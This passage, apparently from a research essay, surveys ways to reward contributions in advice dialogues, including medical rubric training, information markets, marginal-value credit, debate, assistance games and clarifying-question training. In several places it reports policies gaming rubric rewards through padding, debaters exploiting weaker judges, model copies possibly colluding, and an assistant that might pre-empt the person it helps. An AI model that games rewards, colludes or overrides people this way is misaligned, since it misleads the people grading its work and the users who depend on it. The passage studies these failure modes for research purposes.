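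The choice of grader also affects the result. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested a system that their employer sells. One version scored 61.7% when GPT-5.4 graded its replies and 67.7% when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The system runs on Gemini models, so the second grader may have favoured a style like its own, but the two scores alone aren't enough to show whether it did.

In both benchmarks, the model receives a conversation up to a certain point and the rubric grades only its next reply (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026). The earlier messages still matter. The user has written more than once in 115 of the 525 newer conversations, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that showing their system the full conversation instead of just the last message raised its overall score by five or six points.

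A rubric is therefore a turn-level reward with a fixed history. It can reward A if the lawyer thought to add a criterion for asking about the deposit. It can't show that an unexpected question was valuable, because the test ends before anyone answers it. It also doesn't divide credit between A and B, since the weights are the lawyer's estimates of importance and nobody has compared dialogues with and without each contribution.

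OpenAI now uses this kind of judgement on a large scale. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so physicians have in total reviewed fewer than one response for every thousand messages in a single week. This is close to Ought's idea of judging a little and generalising from it. Unlike OpenAI, Ought uses a lottery to select contributions at random from those it has to pay for, which makes its average correct.

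### Training on rubrics

Some researchers train directly on the physicians' criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 of the HealthBench conversations and tests on the other 1,000. In *RubricsTree* (2026), the researchers chose conversations with criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as when to send someone to emergency care, because agreement makes the reward less noisy. They then scored the replies with their own rubrics. A policy trained only on points of agreement would get little guidance on a question like the tenant's, where competent lawyers could reasonably disagree.

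Physicians can't write a rubric for every training question, so other teams have language models write them. *ClinAlign* (2026) compares a model's draft rubrics with drafts that physicians had edited. The unedited drafts improved the trained models, and the edited ones improved them further, especially on HealthBench. The researchers then extracted general principles from the physicians' work and used them to generate rubrics for 16,872 more questions. These rubrics were competitive with the edited ones, so some of the physicians' judgement carried over to questions they had never seen.

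*ConRub-Med* (2026) tries to improve the drafts without physicians by building each rubric from a consensus instead of relying on a single model. Two experts each judged 99.3% of a sample of the criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% to 87% when one model wrote the rubric. But relevance is an easier standard than completeness. A rubric for the tenant could contain only relevant criteria and still omit the deadline.

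A policy can also learn to satisfy rubrics without learning more medicine. The table compares two models before and after training, using figures from the *KMed-31B Technical Report*. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and MedXpertQA consists of difficult exam questions.

| Training | HealthBench Hard, before | HealthBench Hard, after | MedXpertQA, before | MedXpertQA, after |
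|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRub-Med, on Qwen3-32B | 9.5 | 33.2 | 22.4% | 17.6% |
| KMed-31B, on Gemma 4 31B | 23.8 | 51.5 | 58.6% | 58.6% |

ConRub-Med more than tripled the rubric score, while exam accuracy fell by nearly five points. The KMed team, at the Korean company NAVER, avoided such a fall by training separate models on exam questions and open consultations and then combining them. The combined model's rubric score more than doubled, but its exam accuracy did not change and its accuracy on published clinical cases stayed at about 78%. The model probably became better at using what it already knew, for example by asking for missing information, which its training examples encouraged. That helps the asker, but the higher rubric score is not evidence of greater medical knowledge.

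Part of the improvement may also come from length. The KMed report notes that longer replies tend to meet more criteria, and its main HealthBench scores are not adjusted for length, although HealthBench Professional defines a score that is. Without a length penalty, an extra paragraph can raise the score and can lower it only by triggering a negative criterion, so the policy is rewarded for padding, as a contributor in Ought's market is.

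*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how policies exploit rubrics in training, including rewards from a weak grader. The researchers found the same patterns on HealthBench as with their own rubrics, but the effects were smaller. They link the smaller effects to HealthBench's mix of criteria, about 22.5% of which concern something a reply should avoid, compared with 8.6% in their own rubrics.

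Experts' rubrics need checking too. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a test for rubrics used to grade medical notes. A clinician picks the best and the worst of several notes on the same case, and a language model scores both notes three times with the clinician's rubric. The rubric passes only if the lowest score for the best note is higher than the highest score for the worst. Twenty clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 1,646 (about 28%) passed.

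The clinicians were judging how faithfully a note recorded a consultation. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that this is separate from whether the medical decisions were good. Rubrics for advice may be harder to get right, but the test would still be useful in the tenant's case. A lawyer could write one sound reply and one friendly but misleading reply, and reject any rubric that failed to distinguish them.

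Ought's random evaluations could catch errors that remain after such a test. The rubric score would be the prediction f, and an expert's direct verdict on the reply would be r. Suppose a padded reply scores 0.8 on the rubric but an expert would give it 0.5. If the expert checks each reply with probability ε = 0.05, the corrected reward is 0.8 without a check and 0.8 − 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = −5.2 with one, so the average is 0.5. The standard deviation is 1.3, more than twice that average, so the policy would have to produce many padded replies before the correction could be distinguished from the noise.

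## Letting later contributions correct the value of earlier ones

Random checks need an expert from outside the dialogue, but sometimes another helper in the dialogue already knows what is wrong with a contribution and would point it out for a share of the reward. Several researchers have therefore designed rewards that depend on what later contributors add. The asker still decides what each contribution was worth, but only after hearing the corrections.

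### Buying information without knowing what it is

Suppose a lawyer offers to sell the tenant an explanation of the claim (B). The tenant can't tell what the explanation is worth without reading it, but after reading it no longer needs to buy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now known as the buyer's inspection paradox.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, address it with a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. A language model acts as the buyer's agent:

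1. It posts a question and a budget.
2. Sellers' agents respond with passages of text, each with a price.
3. The buyer's agent reads the most relevant passages and decides which to buy.
4. It keeps those and erases the rest from its memory.

A seller can therefore show a passage in full without giving it away. The agent can also ask follow-up questions and buy more before writing an answer.

The market sold passages from 725 research papers on language models. The team had a model write questions from individual passages and kept the best 110, so each question had at least one passage known to answer it. In one test, the buyer's agent chose among that passage and two others on the same subject, seeing either the full text or only the paper and section titles. The table shows how reading the text changed the agent's purchases, in percentage points.

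| Model | Only the right passage | Right passage and others | Only others | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | +18.3 | −13.1 | −6.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4 | +17.2 | +1.4 | −14.8 | −6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +3.8 | −3.5 | −6.7 |

The changes for each model should add up to zero but are off by 1.5 to 3 points, so the figures are approximate. Reading helped GPT-4 find the right passage. Llama 2 had often bought that passage already, and reading mainly led it to buy fewer unnecessary ones alongside it.

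Rahaman and colleagues also ran the whole market with Llama 2 as the buyer. For the same spending, its answers were better when it could read before buying, especially at higher spending. When it couldn't, quality stopped improving after about $50 of simulated money. GPT-4 judged the answers, and on a sample of 50 comparisons it agreed with two human evaluators about as often as the two agreed with each other.

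Every model's choices depended partly on the order of the passages. GPT-3.5 often bought the same information twice in different words, unless it first wrote out an argument between a thorough buyer and a thrifty one. These models are now old, and newer ones may choose better. A more lasting limitation is that the sellers could not change their prices or rewrite their passages to appeal to the agent. The experiments therefore show that reading helps an agent find relevant text, but not whether it helps the agent spot misleading text.

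The paper also states a theorem that inspection never lowers the buyer's expected benefit. Its proof assumes that seeing the content can never make a passage less desirable, but a main reason to inspect passages is to reject bad ones. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) prove a corrected version in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*. A buyer who updates probabilities correctly will, on average, decide at least as well after reading something as before, because the buyer can ignore it.

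### When a true statement misleads

A buyer can't tell from reading a passage what the seller left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with a forecast. A buyer thinks an event has a probability of 0.1. A seller knows two facts. The first alone would raise the probability to 0.4, but both together raise it only to 0.2. For the tenant, the event might be winning in court. The first fact is that another tenant in the building won a similar case, and the second is that the other tenant had a signed inventory, which this tenant lacks.

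The buyer reports a probability x and scores log x if the event happens and log(1 − x) if it doesn't. If new information changes the buyer's belief from 0.1 to p, the expected gain from changing the report is

p × log(p ÷ 0.1) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ 0.9).

The immediate gain is 0.31 for the first fact alone (p = 0.4) and 0.04 for both (p = 0.2). A seller who earns the immediate gain therefore gets seven times as much for leaving out the second fact, which puts the first in context. Everything the seller says is true, and an agent that inspects the first fact before buying it cannot know that the second exists.

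### Asking the market about its own offers

One remedy is to treat "Should I buy this?" as a new question for the market. Before the tenant's agent buys the fact about the neighbour's case, it asks what else it should know, and another seller can offer the missing context. The agent can then ask about that offer too, repeating the process to a fixed depth. A Dialog Market would similarly open a second dialogue to evaluate a contribution.

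Under successive inspection, the simplest version, the buyer uses each purchase only for the decision that prompted it. The paper shows the flaw with a choice of food. Boiled legumes are the best option, rice is unhealthy and raw legumes are toxic. Sellers first offer two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. To help the buyer choose between these facts, another seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer can't use that last fact when choosing the food, the best plan is to buy only the warning about legumes and eat rice. Under recursive inspection, the buyer keeps everything it has bought, so it chooses boiled legumes.

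Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh claim to prove that, before seeing any offers, an ideal buyer should expect to do at least as well with recursive inspection as with any other protocol in which each decision uses only information the buyer has bought at the asking price.

As stated, the theorem is too broad, because the choice of what to buy can carry information. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the tenant should bring the claim. The right decision is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and a legal opinion that settles the matter costs 100. Sellers also offer two free and irrelevant facts. The agent could read the opinion, decline to buy it, and take the first free fact if the opinion favours the claim and the second if it doesn't. A tenant who knew this code would always decide correctly and gain 10. The code satisfies the paper's definition of an admissible protocol. Recursive inspection uses only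 the content of the free facts, so the tenant always brings the claim and gains 6 on average. The theorem needs a further condition that rules out such codes.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have written software for a question-and-answer site that uses recursive inspection, but they report no experiments with it.

### Valuing each change at the end

Recursive inspection suits sellers who already have the information and can offer it cheaply. An AI system in training has to generate each contribution, so the same paper proposes a second method, the marginal-value mechanism. Copies of the model contribute in turn until one of them has nothing worth adding. After each contribution, the trainer records the decision d_n that the asker would make at that point. When the exchange is over, the reward is

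reward for contribution n = E[U(d_n) − U(d_{n−1}) | everything said] − cost of contribution n.

Here U is the value of a decision to the asker, and E is the asker's expectation after hearing everything. Each contribution's reward is how much it improved the decision, judged by what the asker knows at the end. In the forecasting example, with no costs, the rewards change as follows.

| Contribution | Change in forecast | Value when the asker hears it | Value at the end |
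|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 0.1 to 0.4 | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| Missing context | 0.4 to 0.2 | +0.09 | +0.09 |

The first fact now gets a negative reward because it moved the forecast further from 0.2. The two rewards add up to 0.04, the gain from the first forecast to the last.

The tenant's deadline works the same way. Suppose one helper recommends the claim and a second checks the date. If the claim is too late, bringing it would leave the tenant 6 worse off, so the recommendation earns −6 and the check earns +6. If there is still time, the recommendation earns +10 and the check earns 0 because the tenant's decision doesn't change. Half of such claims are late, so the check earns 3 on average, which equals its value.

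However, the mechanism still credits each contribution when it arrives, so in the tenant's original dialogue the question about the deposit (A) earns nothing. Adding later rewards to each contribution's own reward would give A its share, but it would also give the careless recommendation −6 + 6 = 0, so the helper who made it would lose nothing.

### Does the equilibrium result hold?

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh analyse what the copies would say if each wanted to maximise its own reward and expected the others to do the same. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every contribution is the best choice at that point, given how later copies would respond.

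Their theorem uses two definitions. A contribution extends the exchange if it looks worth its cost to an asker who has heard everything up to and including it. A first contribution is inextensible if, for every extension, there is a further extension after which the exchange is again inextensible. Roughly, it can survive every objection. According to the theorem, the following holds in equilibrium:

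- The first contribution is inextensible.
- Every later copy says nothing.
- Among all inextensible first contributions, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to an asker who has heard nothing else.

In the forecasting example, the first copy would state both facts together and earn 0.04.

The published proof has a gap. According to the proof, if the first contribution were not inextensible, the second copy would have a profitable reply, which would contradict the equilibrium. But the second copy can make that reply, so there is no contradiction.

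All the copies have the same knowledge, so the first copy could have included the later additions in its own message. Because the penalty for a combined message is the sum of the penalties for its parts, the first copy would then earn the sum of all the rewards. No later copy accepts a negative reward, since saying nothing earns 0. The combined message therefore earns the first copy at least as much as its original message, and more if any reply earned a positive reward. This is why the first copy earns more by stating both facts (0.04) than by stating the first and waiting for the correction (−0.05).

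The definition of an extension also needs a small correction. The paper's definition includes any contribution with a value of 0 or more, so saying nothing always counts as an extension and the chain of extensions never ends. Requiring a value above 0 fixes this. With that change, the result appears to hold if the exchange is certain to end and copies stay silent whenever they are indifferent.

However, the copies must not know in advance who will speak last. According to the paper, a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward, and the only thing preventing this is that another copy might expose them. The theorem also assumes that the asker interprets every statement correctly and can say what each decision is worth.

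### When the truth costs too much to defend

Even in equilibrium, the asker may not get the best information. The paper gives a counterexample, which the tenant's case can illustrate. Suppose the tenant is inclined to drop the matter but ought to bring the claim. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The model knows three things:

- a cheap fact that favours the claim
- a cheap objection that seems to defeat it
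- an answer to the objection, which costs 100 to establish.

If a copy states the first fact, another copy earns 1 by raising the objection, which leaves the first copy with −1. A copy that included the answer from the start would lose 100 to gain 1. So every copy stays silent, and the tenant drops a good claim.

Bad advice can also go uncorrected when disproving it costs too much. If a recommendation would cost the tenant 50 but disproving it would cost 100, no copy gains by disproving it. This is a realistic problem in law and medicine, where answering a one-line assertion may require an expert report.

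Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the asker's loss never exceeds some measure of the effort needed to defend the right information, but they have not yet proved this. Their ideal is the choice the asker would make with all of the model's knowledge. They call it "extrapolated volition", a standard that has critics.

### Why helpers wait

The repaired proof works because the first copy knows everything the others know, but human helpers know different things. Suppose one helper thinks of asking about the deposit (A) and another knows the law (B). Under credit on arrival, A earns 8 if it comes second and 0 if it comes first, and B earns 10 if it comes second and 2 if it comes first, so both helpers have a reason to wait.

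*Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2009) analysed this kind of waiting on sites such as Yahoo! Answers. In its model, each of n helpers has one piece of information and chooses a round in which to post it. Helpers can post only once, but they can combine their piece with everything already posted. Any i pieces together are worth v(i). The asker closes the question when the value passes a threshold unknown to the helpers and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and v(n). Under the best-answer rule, the asker then gives one point to an answer from the latest round, chosen at random if there are several.

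Suppose there are three helpers, and one piece is worth 2, two are worth 5 and three are worth 10. The pieces are complements, meaning that each one adds more than the last. If all three helpers post at once, each has a one-in-three chance of the point. A helper who lets the other two go first wins if the question is still open afterwards, which happens with probability 1 − 5 ÷ 10 = 50%. A helper therefore does better by waiting in every round except the last. Jain and colleagues prove that with complements the only stable outcome is for everyone to post in the last round, which is the worst result for an asker who wants help soon. With substitutes, where each piece adds less than the last, everyone posts in the first round.

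They also study two other rules. Approval voting gives a point to each of the k most recent answers. Proportional share divides one point according to how much each round increased the value, so it gives credit on arrival. The table shows a helper's expected points for posting immediately with the others and for waiting. In the second set of values, the pieces depend more strongly on one another.

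| Rule | Post now (values 2, 5, 10) | Wait (values 2, 5, 10) | Post now (values 1, 4, 10) | Wait (values 1, 4, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Approval voting, two winners | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Proportional share | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Approval voting removes the reason to wait in both cases. But if everyone else waits for the last round, a helper still has no reason to go first, so the bad outcome in which everyone waits also remains stable. Proportional share rules out that outcome in the first case but not the second. Even in the first case, Jain and colleagues could not rule out stable outcomes in which helpers post in different rounds.

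Strong complements are hard to handle under any of these rules. If there are ten helpers and each contribution adds ten times as much as the one before, approval voting works only if at least nine of the ten get a point. The asker would be rewarding almost everyone, including anyone who posted an empty reassurance.

These results assume that helpers care only about points and that the asker values every answer correctly. There is some evidence that later answers benefit from earlier ones. Jain and colleagues cite a study of a Korean forum where askers could choose several best answers. In the forum's C++ programming section, askers chose the last answer 69% of the time and the one before it 51% of the time.

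### Sharing reasons as well as conclusions

Helpers also need to know the reasons for each other's beliefs. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, give an example that fits the tenant's case. Suppose a missing deposit has three equally likely explanations, and one expert has ruled out the second while another has ruled out the third. If each reports only a probability for the first, both say ½. Their combined evidence makes the first explanation certain, but if they suspect that they have both ruled out the same one, they will stay at ½.

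The proposed solution is a prediction market with a chat. Participants trade play money on whether a hypothesis is true and share what they know in the chat. When trading ends, a random draw decides which side wins, so the market can pay out without anyone finding out the real answer. The "true" side's chance of winning equals the final price, for example 90% at a final price of 0.9.

Osipov and Osipov argue that such a market can reach an equilibrium in which experts reveal their information and trade as if the truth would settle their bets. This result is also theoretical, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a market with only prices failed to combine the traders' information in half the cases. When all the information was public, the final price was right every time. A market of this kind could estimate the tenant's chance of winning.

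### Debate and market-making

Two older proposals for training AI systems also reward contributors for exposing each other's mistakes. In market-making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, one model predicts what probability a person will eventually settle on, while another looks for information that would change the person's mind. The marginal-value mechanism extends this idea from yes-or-no forecasts to other decisions.

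In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less picks the winner. Debate rewards a whole side, so it doesn't divide credit among the contributions. But a trainer could hold a debate about a single contribution, for example over whether B states the law correctly, and use the verdict as a deep evaluation.

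Debate is also the only proposal here that researchers have repeatedly tested with people. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh tested neither of their mechanisms with people, and the Information Bazaar used people only to check its automatic evaluator. Experiments on debate are therefore the closest evidence on whether someone who lacks the relevant knowledge takes in a correction.

### Experiments with human judges

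Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles asking one adviser whose interests the asker doesn't know. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites evidence that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many human errors in consultancy happen because the consultant obscures relevant evidence. Leaving out the context in the forecasting example is the same failure.

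*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people's judgements of claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. In the second study, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and each person judged only one debate. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after the debates.

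| Experiment | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate helped in both studies and consultancy did not. The larger gain is less impressive because the judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

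Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the increase is not evidence of a real effect.

Corrections may work least well for the people who need them most. In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. The style of an argument also matters. Presentation alone shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026).

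### Experiments with models as judges

Since people can't judge every dialogue in training, a weaker language model would often have to take their place. Results for such judges are mixed. In one setting tested by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. In most other settings, debate didn't help models nearly as much as it helped the human judges, and no method of combining several models' verdicts significantly improved accuracy. Models did better in the COVID-19 study, where those playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

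*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) may explain some of the null results. In its experiments, one model proposed an answer and a critic decided whether to agree, in fields where a program can verify the answer. Debate helped the judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said; otherwise it made no difference. A single critique achieved most of the benefit of a longer debate. If this holds for legal advice, a trainer could get most of that benefit by paying one competent lawyer to object to B, provided the judge can look up the law the lawyer cites.

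Carro and colleagues cite early evidence on using debate in training. In one 2026 study, debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. In another, it improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker judge.

In both studies in the table that used human judges, one of the two answers was correct. Neither study tested a debate such as one between two lawyers who agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the tenant should bring the claim.

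## Basing the reward on the asker's own values

When lawyers agree on the facts but not on the advice, they may be assuming different things about what the tenant wants. One way to settle this is to divide the work of judging. Experts estimate what each option would bring about, and the asker decides how much each consequence matters. The value of an option is then a weighted sum:

value of an option = Σ (asker's weight for a consequence × expert's score for it).

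Suppose a lawyer scores two options from 0 to 10 for money and for the relationship with the landlord. Two tenants who weight these differently would value the options as follows.

| | Suing | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| Score for money | 9 | 5 |
| Score for the relationship | 1 | 8 |
| Value if money has weight 0.8 and the relationship 0.2 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Value if money has weight 0.3 and the relationship 0.7 | 3.4 | 7.1 |

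The lawyer's scores are the same for both tenants, but the right advice is different. Suing is better whenever the weight on money is above about 0.64. The lawyer needs to score the options only once, and a trainer can then combine the scores with any tenant's weights. If the lawyer later learns that the deadline has passed, the score for money changes but the weights do not.

The formula also gives a value for asking the tenant what matters. If both kinds of tenant are equally likely, the average weights are 0.55 and 0.45. On average, suing is worth 5.40 and negotiating 6.35, so a helper who doesn't ask should recommend negotiating. A helper who asks can recommend the better option to each tenant, for an average of (7.4 + 7.1) ÷ 2 = 7.25. The question is therefore worth 7.25 − 6.35 = 0.90.

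All of that gain comes from the tenant who cares mostly about money, who gains 1.80 by switching from negotiating to suing. The other tenant would have negotiated anyway and gains nothing. If the market paid for the question based on its result in a single dialogue, it would pay 1.80 half the time and 0 otherwise.

If the two possible weights on money were 0.3 and 0.6, negotiating would be best for both tenants, so the question would be worth nothing, but an information-gain reward would still credit it.

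### Where facts and values mix

The tenant's weights and the lawyer's scores are less separate than they appear in the formula. A tenant can't sensibly set a weight on money without knowing how much is at stake. Someone who would fall out with the landlord over £3,000 might not do so over £300, yet a lawyer could give either sum a 9 as the best result available. The lawyer therefore has to describe the consequences before the tenant sets the weights, and the description can influence the weights.

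The lawyer also chooses which consequences to list. If the list leaves out the stress of going to court, the tenant can't give it any weight. The choice depends partly on what the lawyer thinks matters, so the tenant should be able to add to the list.

Some weights reflect predictions. A tenant may give the relationship with the landlord a weight of 0.7 because they believe a friendly landlord will renew the lease. If the landlord has already decided to sell the building, a good relationship won't get the lease renewed. A helper could ask why the relationship matters and replace it on the list with "being able to stay", which the lawyer can score.

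A weighted sum also assumes that each consequence adds its value separately. Suppose the tenant will lose the flat unless they pay a debt, and only a money score of at least 7 would cover it. Good terms with the landlord then have no value without the money, but the sum still includes 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 for the relationship when scoring negotiation. Raising the weight on money would correctly favour suing, but it would give the wrong ranking among options that all cover the debt.

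Risk causes a similar problem. A money score of 5 could mean a guaranteed moderate payment or an even chance of 10 or 0. The tenant should decide whether to take the gamble, but a lawyer who reports only the average hides that choice.

### Learning the weights in an assistance game

People rarely state their weights as numbers, so a helper usually has to infer them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game:

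1. The game draws a starting situation and a set of reward parameters θ, such as the tenant's weights.
2. The person knows θ. The assistant knows only how likely each possible θ is.
3. At each step, both choose an action and see what the other has done.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, their actions and θ.

The assistant's reward depends on the person's actual weights instead of a rating, so flattery alone does not increase it. Asking about those weights is worthwhile whenever the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When the assistant has no further chance to learn, it should act on the average of the weights it considers possible. The helper who didn't ask the tenant should therefore recommend negotiating.

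The person also has a reason to teach the assistant their values. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But an assistant that sees two staples will make 90 more staples, worth 45.9 to this person, while an assistant that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the assistant's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although a person working alone would do so only when θ is exactly ½.

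A tenant who opens by saying how long they have lived in the flat may be doing the same thing. The remark is evidence of how much they want to stay, even though it has no bearing on the claim.

Finding the best joint strategy is hard. In the original method, the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor and the need to assume that the person acts perfectly rationally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reports that earlier learning algorithms performed well in practice but had no proof that they would play optimally, and it proposes learning methods for communication games, a subclass of assistance games.

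### Assistance at a larger scale

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a building game based on Minecraft. The person can see a plan of a house, and the assistant has to work out from the person's actions what to build. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

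PPO hardly worked. The shared reward depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest signal was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. That made the credit less noisy, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from doing something in order to do it itself. A helper rewarded separately for each contribution to the tenant's dialogue has the same incentive to contribute something before the tenant does.

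The solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. The table shows results with a simulated person and houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
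| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then retrained the assistant with a more realistic simulated person and tested it with real players. The players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when building alone. Players were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the others. The team did not compare it with an assistant trained on human preferences, a method they thought would be hard to apply to single moves in the game.

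They suggest extending the method to conversation. A trainer would write descriptions of many tasks, have one language model play a person with one of these tasks, and have another judge whether the conversation completed it. The judge would see the task description, so an assistant that convinced the simulated person without completing the task would score badly. For the tenant, the hidden description would contain the weights, and the judge would also need the lawyer's scores. Without them, it could check whether the advice matched the tenant's aims but not whether the advice would achieve them.

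### Questions that pay off later

A clarifying question can look like a poor reply because it contains no advice. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by what follows it. From each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns, and

reward for a reply = average score of the simulated conversations that follow it.

The score of a conversation is

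task success − min(λ × length, 1) + rating for engagement,

where λ sets the cost of each token that the user has to read or write. Suppose the helper can recommend negotiating at once or first ask what matters to the tenant, and the extra reading costs 0.10. The recommendation scores 6.35, and the question scores 7.25 − 0.10 = 7.15. If the trainer looked only at the next message, the question would get nothing for task success.

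One of the paper's coding examples compares a reply that asks about the user's requirements with one that gives a complete but incorrect program. A language model that scored only how helpful each reply looked gave the program the higher score. Simulating two or three turns ahead gave the question a much higher reward.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user with a document to write, a program to specify or a maths problem to solve.

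| Model | Similarity to target document | Programs that passed | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Same model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model, but the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. On the maths test, 4 points is eight problems out of 200. The interactivity rating rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on documents, which is less surprising because training rewarded engagement directly.

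A study with 201 people gives better evidence. Each person wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three models, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. The prompted model took longer because it kept asking unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it repeated the same ones. One CollabLLM user also had to repeat information they had already given. People can judge whether a personal statement sounds like them, so their ratings are more reliable here than a tenant's rating of legal advice would be.

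After training, CollabLLM also asked for clarification on questions where it didn't help. On a test of questions about a text, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the untrained model, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

### Putting a price on a question

How many questions are too many depends on the person. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give the model an explicit price for each question and each word:

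reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer.

The model receives α and β before it replies. It can then guess what the user means, ask, or answer several interpretations at once. With the tenant, asking is better than guessing if a question lowers the reward by less than 0.90. The helper could also say, "If the money matters most, sue; if you want to stay on good terms, negotiate." That lets the tenant choose without another turn, and it is better than guessing if the extra words lower the reward by less than 0.90.

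Berant and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on simulated conversations in which it could ask at most one question. The results below are accuracy scores, from 0 to 100, on questions about financial documents.

| Policy | Ambiguous: accuracy | Ambiguous: reward | Clear: accuracy | Clear: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 52.3 | 42.4 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| Always ask first | 62.7 | 45.5 | 68.9 | 46.9 |
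| Trained on prices | 65.7 | 54.3 | 79.5 | 65.7 |

The trained model asked for clarification on 43% of the ambiguous questions and 21% of the clear ones. Its accuracy on clear questions rose by eight points, so part of the improvement must come from better answers rather than better decisions about when to ask.

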